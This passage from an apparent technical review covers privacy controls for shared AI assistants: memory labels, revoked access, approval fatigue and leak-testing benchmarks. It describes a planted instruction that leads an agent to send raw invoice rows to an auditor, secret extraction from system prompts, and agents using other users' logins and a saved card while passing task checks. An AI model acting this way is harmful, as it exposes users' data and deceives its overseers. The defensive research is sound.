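A message to a permitted recipient can still contain data the user didn't want to share. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A planted instruction misleads the agent into copying the raw invoice rows into a file and asking to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a check on the recipient alone would allow the message. The software has to use information about both the source of the file's contents and what the user wanted the auditor to have.

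A system can represent purpose by tying a person's rights to the setting in which they are acting. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical records. A doctor must have a permitted role and an assigned relationship with the patient, and the role counts only in the medical setting. By the same logic, Carla could ask about Ben's pay in a payroll workspace but not in a conversation about meeting times.

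Thornton and colleagues tested whether a language model can read each document and decide who may receive it, using contextual integrity. They used 105 invented clinic documents and 24 people, which makes 2,520 possible flows. A person wrote the correct labels, and a fixed program enforced whatever labels it received. With the human labels, the program made every decision correctly. The researchers then substituted labels from six current models in seven configurations.

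The models chose the right sensitivity category for 78% to 86% of the documents but the exact list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80%. Depending on the configuration, applying their labels released 9 to 64 flows that the policy forbade and blocked 26 to 100 that it allowed. Labelling the same documents five times with identical requests changed between 13 and 124 decisions. A majority vote across the five runs didn't reliably help, and for one model it produced more forbidden releases than any single run.

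Part of the mismatch may be ordinary disagreement, since one person wrote the reference labels, but the changes between runs don't depend on those labels. In a separate test on 214 flows from court cases under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, the most accurate model was right 87.8% of the time but permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures the law prohibits.

Thornton and colleagues explain that a document's contents don't determine who should receive it. A payslip visibly contains salary data, but nothing in it shows that Carla may read it and Ana may not. They suggest that a model could draft the description and a responsible person could set the readers, but they haven't tested this.

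### What a refusal reveals

Sabelfeld and Sands note that even a failed log-in reveals information, because the person learns that the password they tried is wrong. A blocked message can also reveal information, and how much depends on what the decision to block it was based on.

Suppose Ben asks for Ana's appointments, and the software refuses because he isn't allowed to read her calendar. It would refuse even if the calendar were empty, so he learns nothing about her week. A check that examines the contents is riskier. If it blocked "Ana has an appointment at ten" but allowed the same sentence with "three", Ben could find the right hour by trying them all. FlowSeal instructs its checking model to block text that confirms or denies a protected fact. This is the right rule, provided the model applies it the same way to true and false guesses.

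When *Privacy Conductor* denies access to a document, it can either withhold the document silently or tell the model why. In a channel, the model may announce that Ana is free if her calendar is withheld silently, or repeat the reason if it is given one. The software could instead give Ben a fixed reply, such as "I can't share calendar details here, but you can ask Ana", and put the details in a log that only Ana can open. The reply should be the same whether Ana has said no, hasn't answered yet, or has nothing in her calendar.

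### Approvals nobody reads

An assistant can ask the owner to approve each exception, but people approve most of what they are asked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product that includes this checker, and approving commands differs from approving messages to colleagues, but any system that asks often could see a similar decline.

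Some people stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31 of the reports, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that a long record of approvals may reflect habit or fatigue, so software shouldn't treat it as evidence of what someone wants. Zhu and Wang's threat model also includes an attacker who floods reviewers with plausible requests until they give in.

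Standing rules should reduce the number of prompts, but only if people use them to make decisions in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. This group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the actions that went beyond the task than people who reviewed every action individually. In the group with rules, 148 such actions went ahead, and participants had personally approved 133 of them.

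Better prompts help people reject unsafe requests. In a study with 80 volunteers, Hossain and colleagues compared four prompt designs. With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. When the prompt also showed the user's original restriction and a full log of the agent's steps, they approved 32.5%. With a version that linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, they approved 24.2%, although the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% with the short description to 85.8% with the linked version, and the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16.

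A good prompt for Ana would therefore show the exact message, its recipients and the information it draws on, for example: "Post 'Thursday at eleven works' in the team channel, where Ben and Carla will see it? This uses your busy hours but no appointment titles." Her standing permission should cover most such cases, so that she gets few enough prompts to read each one. Even with the best design in that study, people let through nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. For Ben's salary, the company should set a "never" rule for the channel, so that a tired colleague is not asked to approve sharing it there.

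## Keeping labels on memory across users and sessions

The release check compares a message's recipients with its label, so it can protect only data that still has a label. The tracking software keeps labels attached during a session. But a note the assistant saves may be retrieved weeks later in somebody else's session, and if the memory store kept only the text, the check has no label to compare with the recipients.

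### How a note loses its label

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes how memory software such as mem0, an open-source package, builds up its store. When new messages arrive, the software searches the store for related notes. A language model reads the messages and notes together and writes new notes, which go back into the store, so the model is soon deriving notes from earlier notes. In one test, a small model copied 14 of 35 planted secrets verbatim into derived notes.

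The label can get lost at several points:

- **Summarising.** The summary is new text. If the software records the assistant as its source, or whoever was logged in, the link to the salary record is gone.
- **Embedding.** To make notes searchable, the software converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Embeddings look anonymous, but much of the text can be recovered from them, so they need the same label as the note.
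- **Merging.** Suppose the wiki and a private message from Carla both mention a June deadline, and the software combines them into one entry. If it keeps the wiki's label, anything else from Carla's message becomes public. If it joins the labels, a public fact becomes private. It's better not to merge notes that have different readers.
- **Caching.** *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes a system that reused a model's saved internal state. The results could differ from those of a fresh computation on the same visible text, because the saved state also carried information from the context in which the model had built it. A label based on the visible text would therefore be wrong.

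The safe rule is to count everything the model saw while writing a note as a source of that note. Ameur and colleagues prove that if this rule is followed and the original inputs are independent of one another, notes that don't descend from an input reveal nothing about it. Inputs may not be independent, for example, when someone states the same secret twice. Ameur and colleagues also study guessing a note's sources by picking the three inputs whose embeddings are closest to the note's, but this method doesn't provide the same guarantee.

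The safe rule brings label creep into memory. Ameur and colleagues measured it through deletion, in a system called LinEra that makes a note unreadable when a user deletes any of its sources. If users delete a random share p of all messages, a note written from f messages survives with probability of about

(1 − p)ᶠ

If 1% of messages are deleted and each note is written from four messages, the formula predicts that 3.9% of notes will be lost. The researchers measured 3.8%. When the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of the notes.

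The same thing happens with reader sets. If the assistant opens both Ana's calendar and Ben's salary record in one day, there may be nobody who is allowed to read a summary of that day. The software should therefore group inputs that have the same readers and have the model write a separate note from each group, with only that group in its context. Short notes may not make the answers worse. Before any deletion, the four-message notes scored 31.8 on questions about the conversations, and the session summaries scored 27.8.

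### What a memory record has to keep

Suppose a scheduled job has the assistant read Ben's salary record on 3 May and store the note "Ben's pay goes up in June". The record should contain more than that sentence:

| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The company | Deciding who may approve new readers |
| Sources | Ben's salary record, version of 1 May | Finding the note when permissions on the source change |
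| Possible writers | Payroll staff | Deciding how far to trust the note |
| Readers at the time of writing | Ben and Carla | Checking recipients |
| Time | Written on 3 May | Telling old notes from new ones |
| Conditions of validity | Budget planning, until the salary record next changes | Preventing use where the note does not apply |

Ordinary software should fill in most of these fields from the login and the tool calls. A model is especially likely to drop the conditions. The survey describes experiments in which stored notes sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had. If Ben says he may be away in August, the note could read "Ben is away in August", and his colleagues would plan around it.

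Even when every note is labeled correctly, an agent can infer a sensitive fact by combining several notes. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) presents 288 invented cases in which no single session contains the sensitive fact, but an agent can work it out from the records of several sessions and may state it during an ordinary task. A long memory makes such inferences more likely, so the record of past disclosures has to cover sessions as well as messages.

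### Separate stores, filters and a final check

The simplest protection is to give every user a separate store. Another is to keep one store and have the search return only the notes that belong to the person asking. A third is to search everything and check who owns the results before the model sees them. MemLeak, an October 2026 study by Mudgal and colleagues, tested all three with synthetic users. According to the survey, each was enough to stop a search from leaking another user's notes.

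In practice, filtering fails when a developer forgets to add a filter. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) found that a system called AgentMemory did not keep users' memories separate, and a later bug report identified a missing filter in one of its shared search functions.

Records of where a note came from protect privacy only if the search uses them. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the system under test could trace all 50 test notes back through four steps to their origins and identify who wrote them. But its search returned forbidden notes in 43.9% of the 164 probes it should have refused. It also missed the right note in 4 of 28 permitted probes.

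A separate store is the safest choice for private notes because it doesn't depend on a filter. It's less suitable for a team, whose members want to benefit from one another's work. For shared notes, a builder should filter before the search ranks its results and then check every returned note again. If the second check finds a note the user isn't allowed to see, the filter has failed, and the system should alert the operator.

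Filtering notes by owner also doesn't work for a team. The company owns the note about Ben's pay, so a filter that returned only Carla's own notes would hide it from her, even though she is allowed to read it. In the channel, the software has to check whether every member is in the note's reader set, as in participant-aware retrieval.

### Deciding who may learn from a note

Sharing notes can make an assistant much more useful. Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Remembers What?* with five synthetic users and seven agents, mostly on programming tasks. Their system, MIXUA, gives each note one of four audiences: one user with one agent, one user with every agent, every user of one agent, or everybody. Versions of MIXUA completed 13 to 16 percentage points more tasks than agents without memory. When notes stayed private to each pair of user and agent, the gain was only 4.3 points.

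In MIXUA, software labels the model's notes instead of the model. It first splits the record of each task into a reusable part and a protected part, and a separate writer handles each. Anything written from the protected part can go only into its owner's memory, regardless of how the model would label it. This is the same principle as grouping inputs by their readers.

To test privacy, the researchers planted personal facts in files that the agents might come across, such as a half-finished loan application, then searched the stored notes for those facts. Three of the four main versions stored none of the facts in a forbidden place across about 18,000 probes each. The fourth had four violations (0.02%), which a periodic review of the store removed.

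That rate is very low, but the agents opened a planted file in only 11% to 26% of their attempts, which means many of the facts had no chance to enter the memory. Preferences leaked more often, with 0.9% to 4.8% of probes finding one user's preference in another user's memory. Most preferences are harmless, but some, such as "Ana takes no meetings on Thursday mornings", might not be.

MIXUA also can't represent an audience larger than one user but smaller than all users. Wang and colleagues give the example of a secret that belongs to one team. Ben's salary, which two people may read, is another example. A builder could keep the separate writers and replace the four audiences with reader sets.

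### Harmless habits that spoil other people's answers

A note can lead the assistant to make mistakes even when everyone is allowed to read it. Suppose Ben tells the assistant in the channel that "the team" in his report means him and Carla, and the assistant saves this. When Ana later asks when the team can meet, the assistant looks for a time that suits Ben and Carla and leaves her out.

Yang and colleagues measured how often one user's conventions contaminate another user's tasks, without an attacker, in agents based on GPT-4o. They wrote 34 conventions that were reasonable for one user, such as rounding costs or reading "last year" as the past twelve months. After one user had introduced a convention, a later user gave the agent a related task that it could otherwise do correctly. The conventions altered 57% to 71% of the later runs. The researchers chose conventions that would cause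 errors in those tasks, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary team would run into the problem.

They then had a language model clean each record before storage by removing local conventions, or discard the record if that was impossible:

| Tasks | Altered runs without cleaning | Altered runs with cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |
| eICU, a clinical database | 71% | 33% |
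| MIMIC-III, a clinical database with a more complex structure | 60% | 41% |

On the Slack tasks, the agent stored only conversation, so deleting the sentence that stated a convention removed the convention almost completely. The clinical agent also stored the program code it had written to answer each question. The cleaner rewrote the text but left the convention in the code, and the agent later used that code as an example when writing new answers.

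Some of these conventions are easy to find in code, such as a rounding rule that may be a single function call, which a better cleaner could delete. A way of working is harder to remove because it affects the order of the steps, how tables are combined and the intermediate results. For conventions about ways of working, cleaning reduced the share of altered runs only from 44% to 41% on MIMIC-III and from 64% to 50% on eICU. Copying was also more common on MIMIC-III, where most questions require combining at least three tables and new code is difficult to write.

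The failure in these experiments was mainly one of scope, because the agent applied a rule outside the task it was meant for. It was also a failure of integrity, because one user influenced another's answer. No secret leaked, and a reader set would not have helped, since every user was allowed to see the conventions. An integrity label would show that Ben had influenced the answer to Ana, but Ben is a trusted colleague, so the software would have no reason to block the answer. The software also needs the conditions under which the rule is valid, in this case "Ben's report only".

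For code, Yang and colleagues suggest storing a cleaned description of the task and having the agent write a fresh program each time. This takes more work, but it's probably worth it when a wrong answer looks right. Without cleaning, 98% of the failures on eICU were confident wrong answers, which the user had no obvious way to notice.

### Whose password is it?

Memory can also let the assistant act as the wrong person. *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a shared store of 763 logins from 99 simulated users. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the search returned somebody else's login. Across 54 setups of the store, only separating it by user removed the problem.

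The agents rarely used these logins. With ordinary notes, one model used them in none of 60 runs. Misuse became common when the user's own login was missing and the memory presented only one login, which belonged to someone else, as the user's record. In a stress test of this situation, seven models acted in the other person's account in 80% to 94% of runs and changed something there in up to 43%.

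Adding the owner's name to the note, with the rest of the text unchanged, reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 runs. The position and form of the name seem to matter. "Earlier session for Norman" at the start of a line worked for every model that had misused the unnamed version, but a tag at the end of a record barely affected some models. Adding an instruction to use only the requester's own logins was also much less effective.

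But the model reads the owner's name only as text, so a wrong name can mislead it. When the notes wrongly named the requester as the owner, two models misused the login in 13 and 19 of 35 runs, and with another wording they did so in 32 and 30. The name therefore has to come from the authenticated session in which the assistant received the login. Guessing the owner later doesn't work well. A language model with a list of all the users identified the owner for 69% of the notes that didn't name one, and for none of those where the username was a phone number.

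So and colleagues treat the owner's name as a second layer behind access control. That seems right, but for passwords a builder can go further and keep them out of the model's memory. Ordinary login software can select the requester's account, so that no wording of a request can make the model use another one.

Checking only whether the task succeeded would miss some of this misuse. In 29 runs, the agent passed the benchmark's official test while using someone else's login. One agent bought the requested earbuds with another person's saved card and passed all nine checks.

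### When Carla loses access

Carla moves to another team on 1 June, and the company removes her from the readers of Ben's salary record. The note from 3 May is still in memory, with Ben and Carla as its readers.

That stored reader set is now out of date, so Carla could still get the note on 2 June. Checking the salary record's current readers instead would block her and give her successor access, which the old label denies.

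However, current permissions apply to the current version of a source. Suppose the company later moves all pay data to another system, leaves only a job description in the old record and opens that record to everyone. A lookup would then show that Ana may read the source of the May note, so the assistant could tell her about Ben's raise.

The safest default uses both:

readers now(m) = readers at writing(m) ∩ ⋂ current readers(s), taken over every source s of note m

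| Request | Label fixed at writing | Lookup at reading | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla asks after losing access | Discloses the note | Refuses | Refuses |
| Carla's successor asks after gaining access | Refuses | Discloses the note | Refuses until the company approves |
| Ana asks after the old record becomes public | Refuses | Discloses the note | Refuses |

With both checks, a stricter permission takes effect at once, while a looser one applies to old notes only after the owner agrees. The company can approve the successor for all the old payroll notes in one step. If Carla returns to the team, she regains access automatically, because the software never deleted her from the stored label. The survey warns of the opposite mistake, where an assistant remembers an earlier refusal and keeps refusing someone whose access has returned.

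The lookup depends on complete source lists. If the assistant wrote a June summary from the May note, the software has to trace the summary back to the salary record. It must also recheck text that has already left the store. For example, Carla may reopen an old thread whose transcript contains the note, which doesn't trigger a memory search. Restoring a backup from May must not restore Carla's access either.

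Existing memory software handles even simpler withdrawals badly. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems an outdated company policy and its replacement. No system enforced the change in every case. Some never recorded that the old policy was invalid, one recorded it but did not expose this to the application, and others exposed it but still returned the old policy. In two systems, the old policy ranked above the new one in every scenario, and the agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

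Shen and colleagues put a guard between the agent and the memory store to check every note when the agent reads it. They designed it for outdated facts, but the approach also applies to readers whose access has been withdrawn. A note such as "Carla handles payroll" can also go out of date, which is another reason to keep permissions out of the assistant's memory altogether.

If the company wants to delete the salary information rather than revoke one reader's access, removing the original record is not enough. Ameur and colleagues found that mem0's delete operation wrote the old text into a history table. In their largest test, an attacker who later obtained all the files and current keys could recover 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion. Encrypting each note under its own key and destroying the deleted note's key still left 67 secrets recoverable, because notes derived from the deleted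 one remained readable.

LinEra calculates each note's key from the keys of its sources. Destroying one source's key makes everything derived from that source unreadable, including copies in backups. The attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets. Destroying the key is too drastic in Carla's case, because Ben is still allowed to read the note. It also can't take back anything that has left the system.

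Users of commercial products can't assume that deletion works either. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested five commercial agents in about 3,800 conversations, and all five still revealed some information after the researchers deleted the agents' memories.

### Model weights as memory without labels

Training also stores information, but in a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Every training document can affect many weights, and there is no list of which documents affected which weight. The software therefore can't filter out the salary record when Ana asks a question, and the only safe label is one that covers the whole model. For this reason, Bhatt and colleagues let people use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read all its training data.

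Tiwari and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023). They divided the restricted training data into security domains and let each domain influence only one module of the model, called an expert. The software activates only the experts whose data the current user may read. A team could have one expert for the wiki and another for payroll. For a message in the channel, the software would leave the payroll expert off, so none of the active weights would depend on Ben's salary.

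The Allen Institute for AI developed this idea in FlexOlmo, released in 2025, for organisations that don't want to hand over their data. Each organisation trains its own expert alongside a shared public model, and others can later include or exclude that expert without retraining the rest.

Modules make it possible to use labels again, but each label has to cover a whole collection. Everyone who uses the payroll expert must be allowed to read all the payroll data it was trained on, so Ben, who may read only his own record, couldn't use it. A separate expert for every employee would be expensive and would have very little data to train on. Facts that have different readers or change often are much better stored in a database with labels than in the model's weights.

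Some newer systems blur this distinction by storing memories as numbers while the assistant is in use. The survey describes MemT-1.0 (2026), which keeps its trained weights fixed but changes a matrix with every update. To correct a fact in the matrix, someone has to find out which updates the model uses to recall it. Revoking a reader's access to the fact would require the same evidence, so a team using such a memory would need a separate matrix for each audience.

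## Testing whether data leaks between users

To test whether an assistant keeps Ana's calendar from Ben, a tester can change what is in the calendar, keep everything else the same, and check whether anything Ben can observe changes. This test, based on noninterference, is better than reading a few replies, which can look fine even if the assistant leaks the calendar in one run out of a hundred or in a tool call that nobody reads.

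### The paired-run test

The tester needs an account for each person and two versions of Ana's data. One version contains the secret, and the other has a harmless entry of similar length in its place, or no entry if Ben must not learn that one exists.

Both versions of Ana's calendar have to agree on anything she has released. If she lets the channel see her busy hours, both should show her as busy on Thursday from ten to eleven, with the title "oncology" in one and "dentist" in the other. Any difference in what Ben sees is then a leak, not something she permitted. *AgentSecBench* (2026) applies the same idea, which it calls noninterference with permitted leakage. In one of its tests, the model's context contains another customer's secret, and the caller has no right to see that customer's data.

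The procedure is as follows:

1. Save a snapshot of the whole assistant, including its memory, files and caches.
2. Restore the snapshot and load one version of Ana's calendar, chosen at random.
3. Send Ben's request from Ben's account, in the same words each time.
4. Record everything Ben can observe, including refusals and delays.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until each version has enough runs.
6. Compare the recordings from the two versions.

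Choosing the version at random stops a slow hour at the model's provider from affecting only one of them.

Random sampling makes outputs differ even between runs with the same calendar, so the tester needs to know how much identical runs vary. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) calls this variation the "floor". The paper studies whether irrelevant information changes the verdicts of security tests, but leak tests face the same problem. When outputs are random, only frequencies over many runs can show a violation.

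The number of runs depends on how small a difference matters. Suppose the assistant proposes Wednesday with probability p₁ under one calendar and p₂ under the other. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. If the probabilities are 50% and 70%, 90 runs per version are enough. If they are 50% and 55%, the tester needs about 1,560.

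Written replies are harder to count, but the tester can check whether someone can tell the two sets apart. A person or a trained classifier studies half of the recordings, labeled by calendar version, and then guesses the version for the other half. If the share of correct guesses is reliably above 50%, Ben could learn something too. With equal numbers of both versions, a true accuracy of A means the distance between the two distributions is at least 2A − 1, so 60% accuracy implies a distance of at least 0.2. Failure to guess correctly is weaker evidence, because a better guesser might succeed.

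### What to record besides the answer

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) lists seven places where an agent system can expose data: the final output, messages between agents, tool arguments, tool results, shared memory, logs, and files the system creates. A tester should capture all seven but can't judge them by the same rule. The calendar tool's result will differ between the two versions because the calendars differ, and that is harmless if only Ana's part of the system receives it. For internal records, the tester has to check who can read them.

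| Where to look | What would count as a leak to Ben |
|---|---|
| Replies and refusals | The assistant declines to discuss Thursday only when the entry is medical |
| Tool arguments | An invitation sent to Ben has "after Ana's oncology visit" in its title |
| Messages between agents | Ana's agent tells Ben's agent why she is away |
| Memory | A note about the appointment is available to Ben's later sessions |
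| Logs, tool results and files | Ben can open a record that contains the entry |

A refusal can itself leak data, which is easy to overlook. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) tested models guarding a secret code by asking them to repeat lists of three-character strings. Some models left out one string and explained that it overlapped with confidential information, which confirmed that it was part of the code. DeepSeek's model gave no such explanation, but its refusals still depended on whether the list contained a fragment of the code.

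The number of recipients matters as well as the number of leaks. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, ran the same tasks with different arrangements of agents. The overall leak rate stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but disclosure to agents that existed only because of the arrangement rose from 0% to as much as 52.2%. The 0% is automatic because the smallest arrangement had no such agents. The choice of software framework alone changed leakage by a factor of about 150, so a test of one framework is poor evidence about another.

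### PiSAs

The most relevant published results come from PiSAs, a benchmark that Gupta and colleagues released in July 2026 and later revised. It has 265 workplace scenarios, such as scheduling meetings, assigning software work and discharging hospital patients. PiSAs labels who may see each fact and, separately, whether the task needs it. Testers can therefore distinguish between an assistant using a fact the task doesn't need and letting a fact reach the wrong person.

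The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, a single agent held all users' data. In the second, each user had an agent, and a coordinator passed on all messages. In the third, the users' agents contacted one another directly. They tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Every agent had a strong privacy instruction to share only what the task strictly required and leave out anything that might be unnecessary.

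The table gives averages over the eight models, without memory:

| Arrangement | Inappropriate facts that surfaced | Restricted facts exposed to a wrong user | Needed facts gathered | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 36.8% | 100% by definition | 96.0% | 71.9% |
| Coordinator | 26.4% | 15.3% | 70.0% | 48.9% |
| Peer agents | 19.0% | 16.3% | 56.9% | 53.4% |

The 100% follows from how Gupta and colleagues define exposure, not from an experiment. They count a fact as exposed once it reaches an agent that serves someone who isn't allowed to have it. A single agent that serves everyone and holds every fact meets this definition before it writes anything. The figure describes the risk in the arrangement, not how often the agent told Ben something about Ana.

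No arrangement came close to being reliable, with between 79.6% and 100% of runs failing, depending on the model and arrangement. A run failed if it surfaced even a single inappropriate fact, exposed a fact to the wrong user, or missed a fact that the task needed. Single agents therefore always failed, and some of the other failures involved no leak.

The rates in the first column count a fact if it surfaced in any of three runs, and they appear to come from a sample of 90 scenarios. The averages per run were lower, at 29.3%, 17.7% and 12.0%. The researchers looked for these facts in messages between agents and in the summary an agent compiled before deciding, but not in the final answer. In one meeting scenario, the single agent mentioned an oncology infusion in its summary, but the schedule it then wrote referred only to attendees being unavailable. The benchmark is also stricter than most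 people would be. Human annotators were more permissive in 80 of the 81 cases where they disagreed with its labels about whether a task could use a fact.

Secrets that seemed relevant to the task leaked far more often than secrets that didn't. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the single agent, personal facts unrelated to the task leaked 0.2% of the time. Private details attached to a useful fact, such as the reason for an absence, leaked 35.7% of the time, and facts that only seemed relevant to the decision leaked 42.9% of the time. A tester who plants a secret about Ana's divorce and asks about meeting times may therefore find no leak in an assistant that would readily reveal her medical appointment.

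#### The effect of memory

Gupta and colleagues tested how memory affects leaks between users, running GPT-5.6 Sol on 36 scenarios. Without memory, peer agents exposed 14.9% to 28.0% of restricted facts to a wrong user, depending on how strong the privacy instruction was. When each agent had a private memory store and all agents also shared one, exposure rose to between 35.6% and 50.0%.

Under the strong instruction, the agents read the shared store instead of asking one another, so the leaks moved there. Messages per run fell from 13.8 to 3.1, and the share of inappropriate facts in them fell from 9.9% to 6.4%, so someone who inspected only the messages would have seen an improvement. In a separate comparison, giving each agent only a private store left exposure at 13.4%, the same as having no memory, which suggests that the sharing caused the increase.

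### Why AgentLeak's figures look different

El Yagoubi and colleagues released AgentLeak in February 2026. In its multi-agent runs, data leaked through messages between agents in 68.8% of cases, through shared memory in 46.7% and through final outputs in 27.2%. A check of only the final output would have passed 41.7% of all runs despite a leak inside the system, which is about three-fifths of the runs that leaked anywhere.

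These figures aren't directly comparable with those from PiSAs. AgentLeak has one coordinator agent and one worker agent, and no second user whose access matters. It counts a leak when an agent passes on any field the task doesn't need, even to an agent working for the same person. A typical scenario contains 29 private fields, of which the task needs three, and sharing any other field fails the run. PiSAs instead reports the share of facts that leaked. AgentLeak also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

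The attacks in half of AgentLeak's scenarios don't explain the high leak rate. Messages leaked private data in 69.3% of runs without an attack and 66.3% of runs with the strongest kind. Tool arguments were no safer than messages. In a smaller test with 100 scenarios per model, agents used them to send unneeded private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of cases.

The 68.8% is a reason for a team to inspect agent messages. It doesn't estimate how often Ben will learn something about Ana, because that depends on whether he or his agent receives those messages.

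### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester runs 300 independent trials and finds no leaks. If the true leak rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

A handy approximation is 3/n for n clean trials, so bringing the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 of them.

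The runs must be independent. If 300 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the assistant either always or never leaks in a given scenario, the repeats add no information and the limit is 9.5%. The scenarios must also resemble real use, because answering a thousand questions about the wiki without a leak is little evidence that the assistant won't leak salaries.

A low average leak rate doesn't protect against someone who searches for the right wording. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, planted secrets in language models and then tried all 4,096 prompts. They found 30 cases in which at least one prompt extracted the secret. A tester who checked only 256 randomly chosen prompts would have missed every leak in an expected 41% of those cases. If only one prompt works, such a test misses it 15 times out of 16, but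 a colleague who keeps trying may still find it.

Feng and Stiller also prove that a leak is easy to verify once found, but that certifying that no prompt can cause one belongs, in general, to a class of problems with no known fast method. This is a reason to keep restricted data out of the context, so that the design supports the claim that nothing leaks, and to use tests to find mistakes in the implementation.

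Tests should also run on the same setup as the real service. When Feng and Stiller processed prompts in batches instead of one at a time, their verdict on whether a model leaked changed in one of 48 cases.

### Tests that cover several sessions

PiSAs clears its memory after every run, which makes runs comparable but hides any leak that needs a second session. For example, if the tester clears the memory after Carla's private question about Ben's pay, the note about his raise is gone before Ana asks about the budget, and the test passes. The reset would also hide the harmless habits that Yang and colleagues saw spreading from one user's tasks to another's.

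The tester should therefore restore the snapshot between trials but never between the sessions of one trial. Each trial would go like this:

1. Carla talks to the assistant about Ben's pay. The record contains a raise in one version and no raise in the other.
2. The session ends, and the assistant finishes any background work, such as summarising the conversation or merging notes.
3. Ana opens a new session and asks whether there is money for a contractor.
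4. The tester compares what Ana observes in the two versions.

A further trial can withdraw Carla's access between the sessions and make her the observer.

Testing with single questions can also underestimate leakage. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of small open models discussing tasks that involved one user's private facts. Up to three times as much leaked over six turns as over one. Some increase is unsurprising because longer conversations offer more chances to leak, but the result matters because coworkers do have long conversations with an assistant that stays in their channel.

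### How far to trust a model judge

Large tests usually use another language model to judge whether a phrase such as "a health thing" discloses Ana's appointment. Gupta and colleagues used two models, whose combined verdict matched the human majority in 88.7% of 768 decisions. Agreement was lowest, at 85.0%, on the summaries that agents compiled before deciding. This level of agreement is good enough to compare arrangements whose leak rates differ by ten percentage points or more, but not to certify that leaks are rare.

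El Yagoubi and colleagues' detector illustrates the problem. It combines planted markers, patterns for things like card numbers, and a model judge. On test passages it found 93.4% of the leaks and raised a false alarm on 4.8% of the clean passages. If 1% of an assistant's messages leak, the detector will report a rate of about

0.01 × 93.4% + 0.99 × 4.8% ≈ 5.7%

and roughly five in six of the flagged messages will be false alarms. With no leaks at all, it would still report 4.8%. A person should therefore read every flagged message when the rate is low, along with a random sample of the others to look for misses.

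Searching for exact text avoids false alarms but misses most leaks. Searching only for the planted markers caught 8% of them. If a search with that detection rate finds nothing in 300 independent runs, the true leak rate could still be about 12%.

The judge should also be separate from the defence under test. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter that checks whether each recipient is allowed to receive a value, and found that 95.5% of the disclosures it let through involved values its detector had missed. A test that relied on the same detector would have missed them too.

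The paired-run test depends less on a judge, because the tester only has to show that two sets of recordings differ. A judge still helps explain the difference and examine internal records.

### Why usefulness needs a score

An assistant that refuses every request leaks very little but is useless. One version of FlowSeal, for example, blocked every message to unknown recipients and completed no ordinary tasks. A leak rate therefore means little without the share of tasks the assistant completed in the same runs.

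In the PiSAs meeting tasks with a coordinator, GPT-6 Astra surfaced fewer of the inappropriate facts than Claude Fable 5.1 (21.8% versus 29.9%), but Astra never produced the right schedule, while Fable always did. Sharma and colleagues saw a similar pattern across seven open models, where those that shared more of what the task required also leaked more.

Two defences can have almost the same leak rate but differ greatly in how much permitted information they let through. Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter let through 29.25% of unauthorised disclosures and 94.1% of the disclosures that recipients were entitled to. Blanket redaction let through 28.3% and 20.5%, respectively. A team that compared only the leak rates would choose redaction and lose most of the information its members need.

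### A checklist for claims of isolation

Vendors often state that their product isolates users' data. A buyer can ask the following questions:

| Question for the vendor | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Which users does the product keep apart? | The claim covers separate companies but not members of one workspace |
| What did the testers inspect? | They read only the final replies |
| How did they establish that a secret had no effect? | They didn't change the secret, or didn't compare identical reruns |
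| What kind of secrets did they plant? | The secrets were random codes or had nothing to do with the task |
| Did memory persist between users' sessions? | Every session began with an empty memory, or nobody tested withdrawn access |
| How many independent scenarios did they run, and what leak rate could the result still hide? | The vendor gives only a total number of runs |
| Did anyone try to extract data? | All the test users were cooperative, or attackers had one attempt each |
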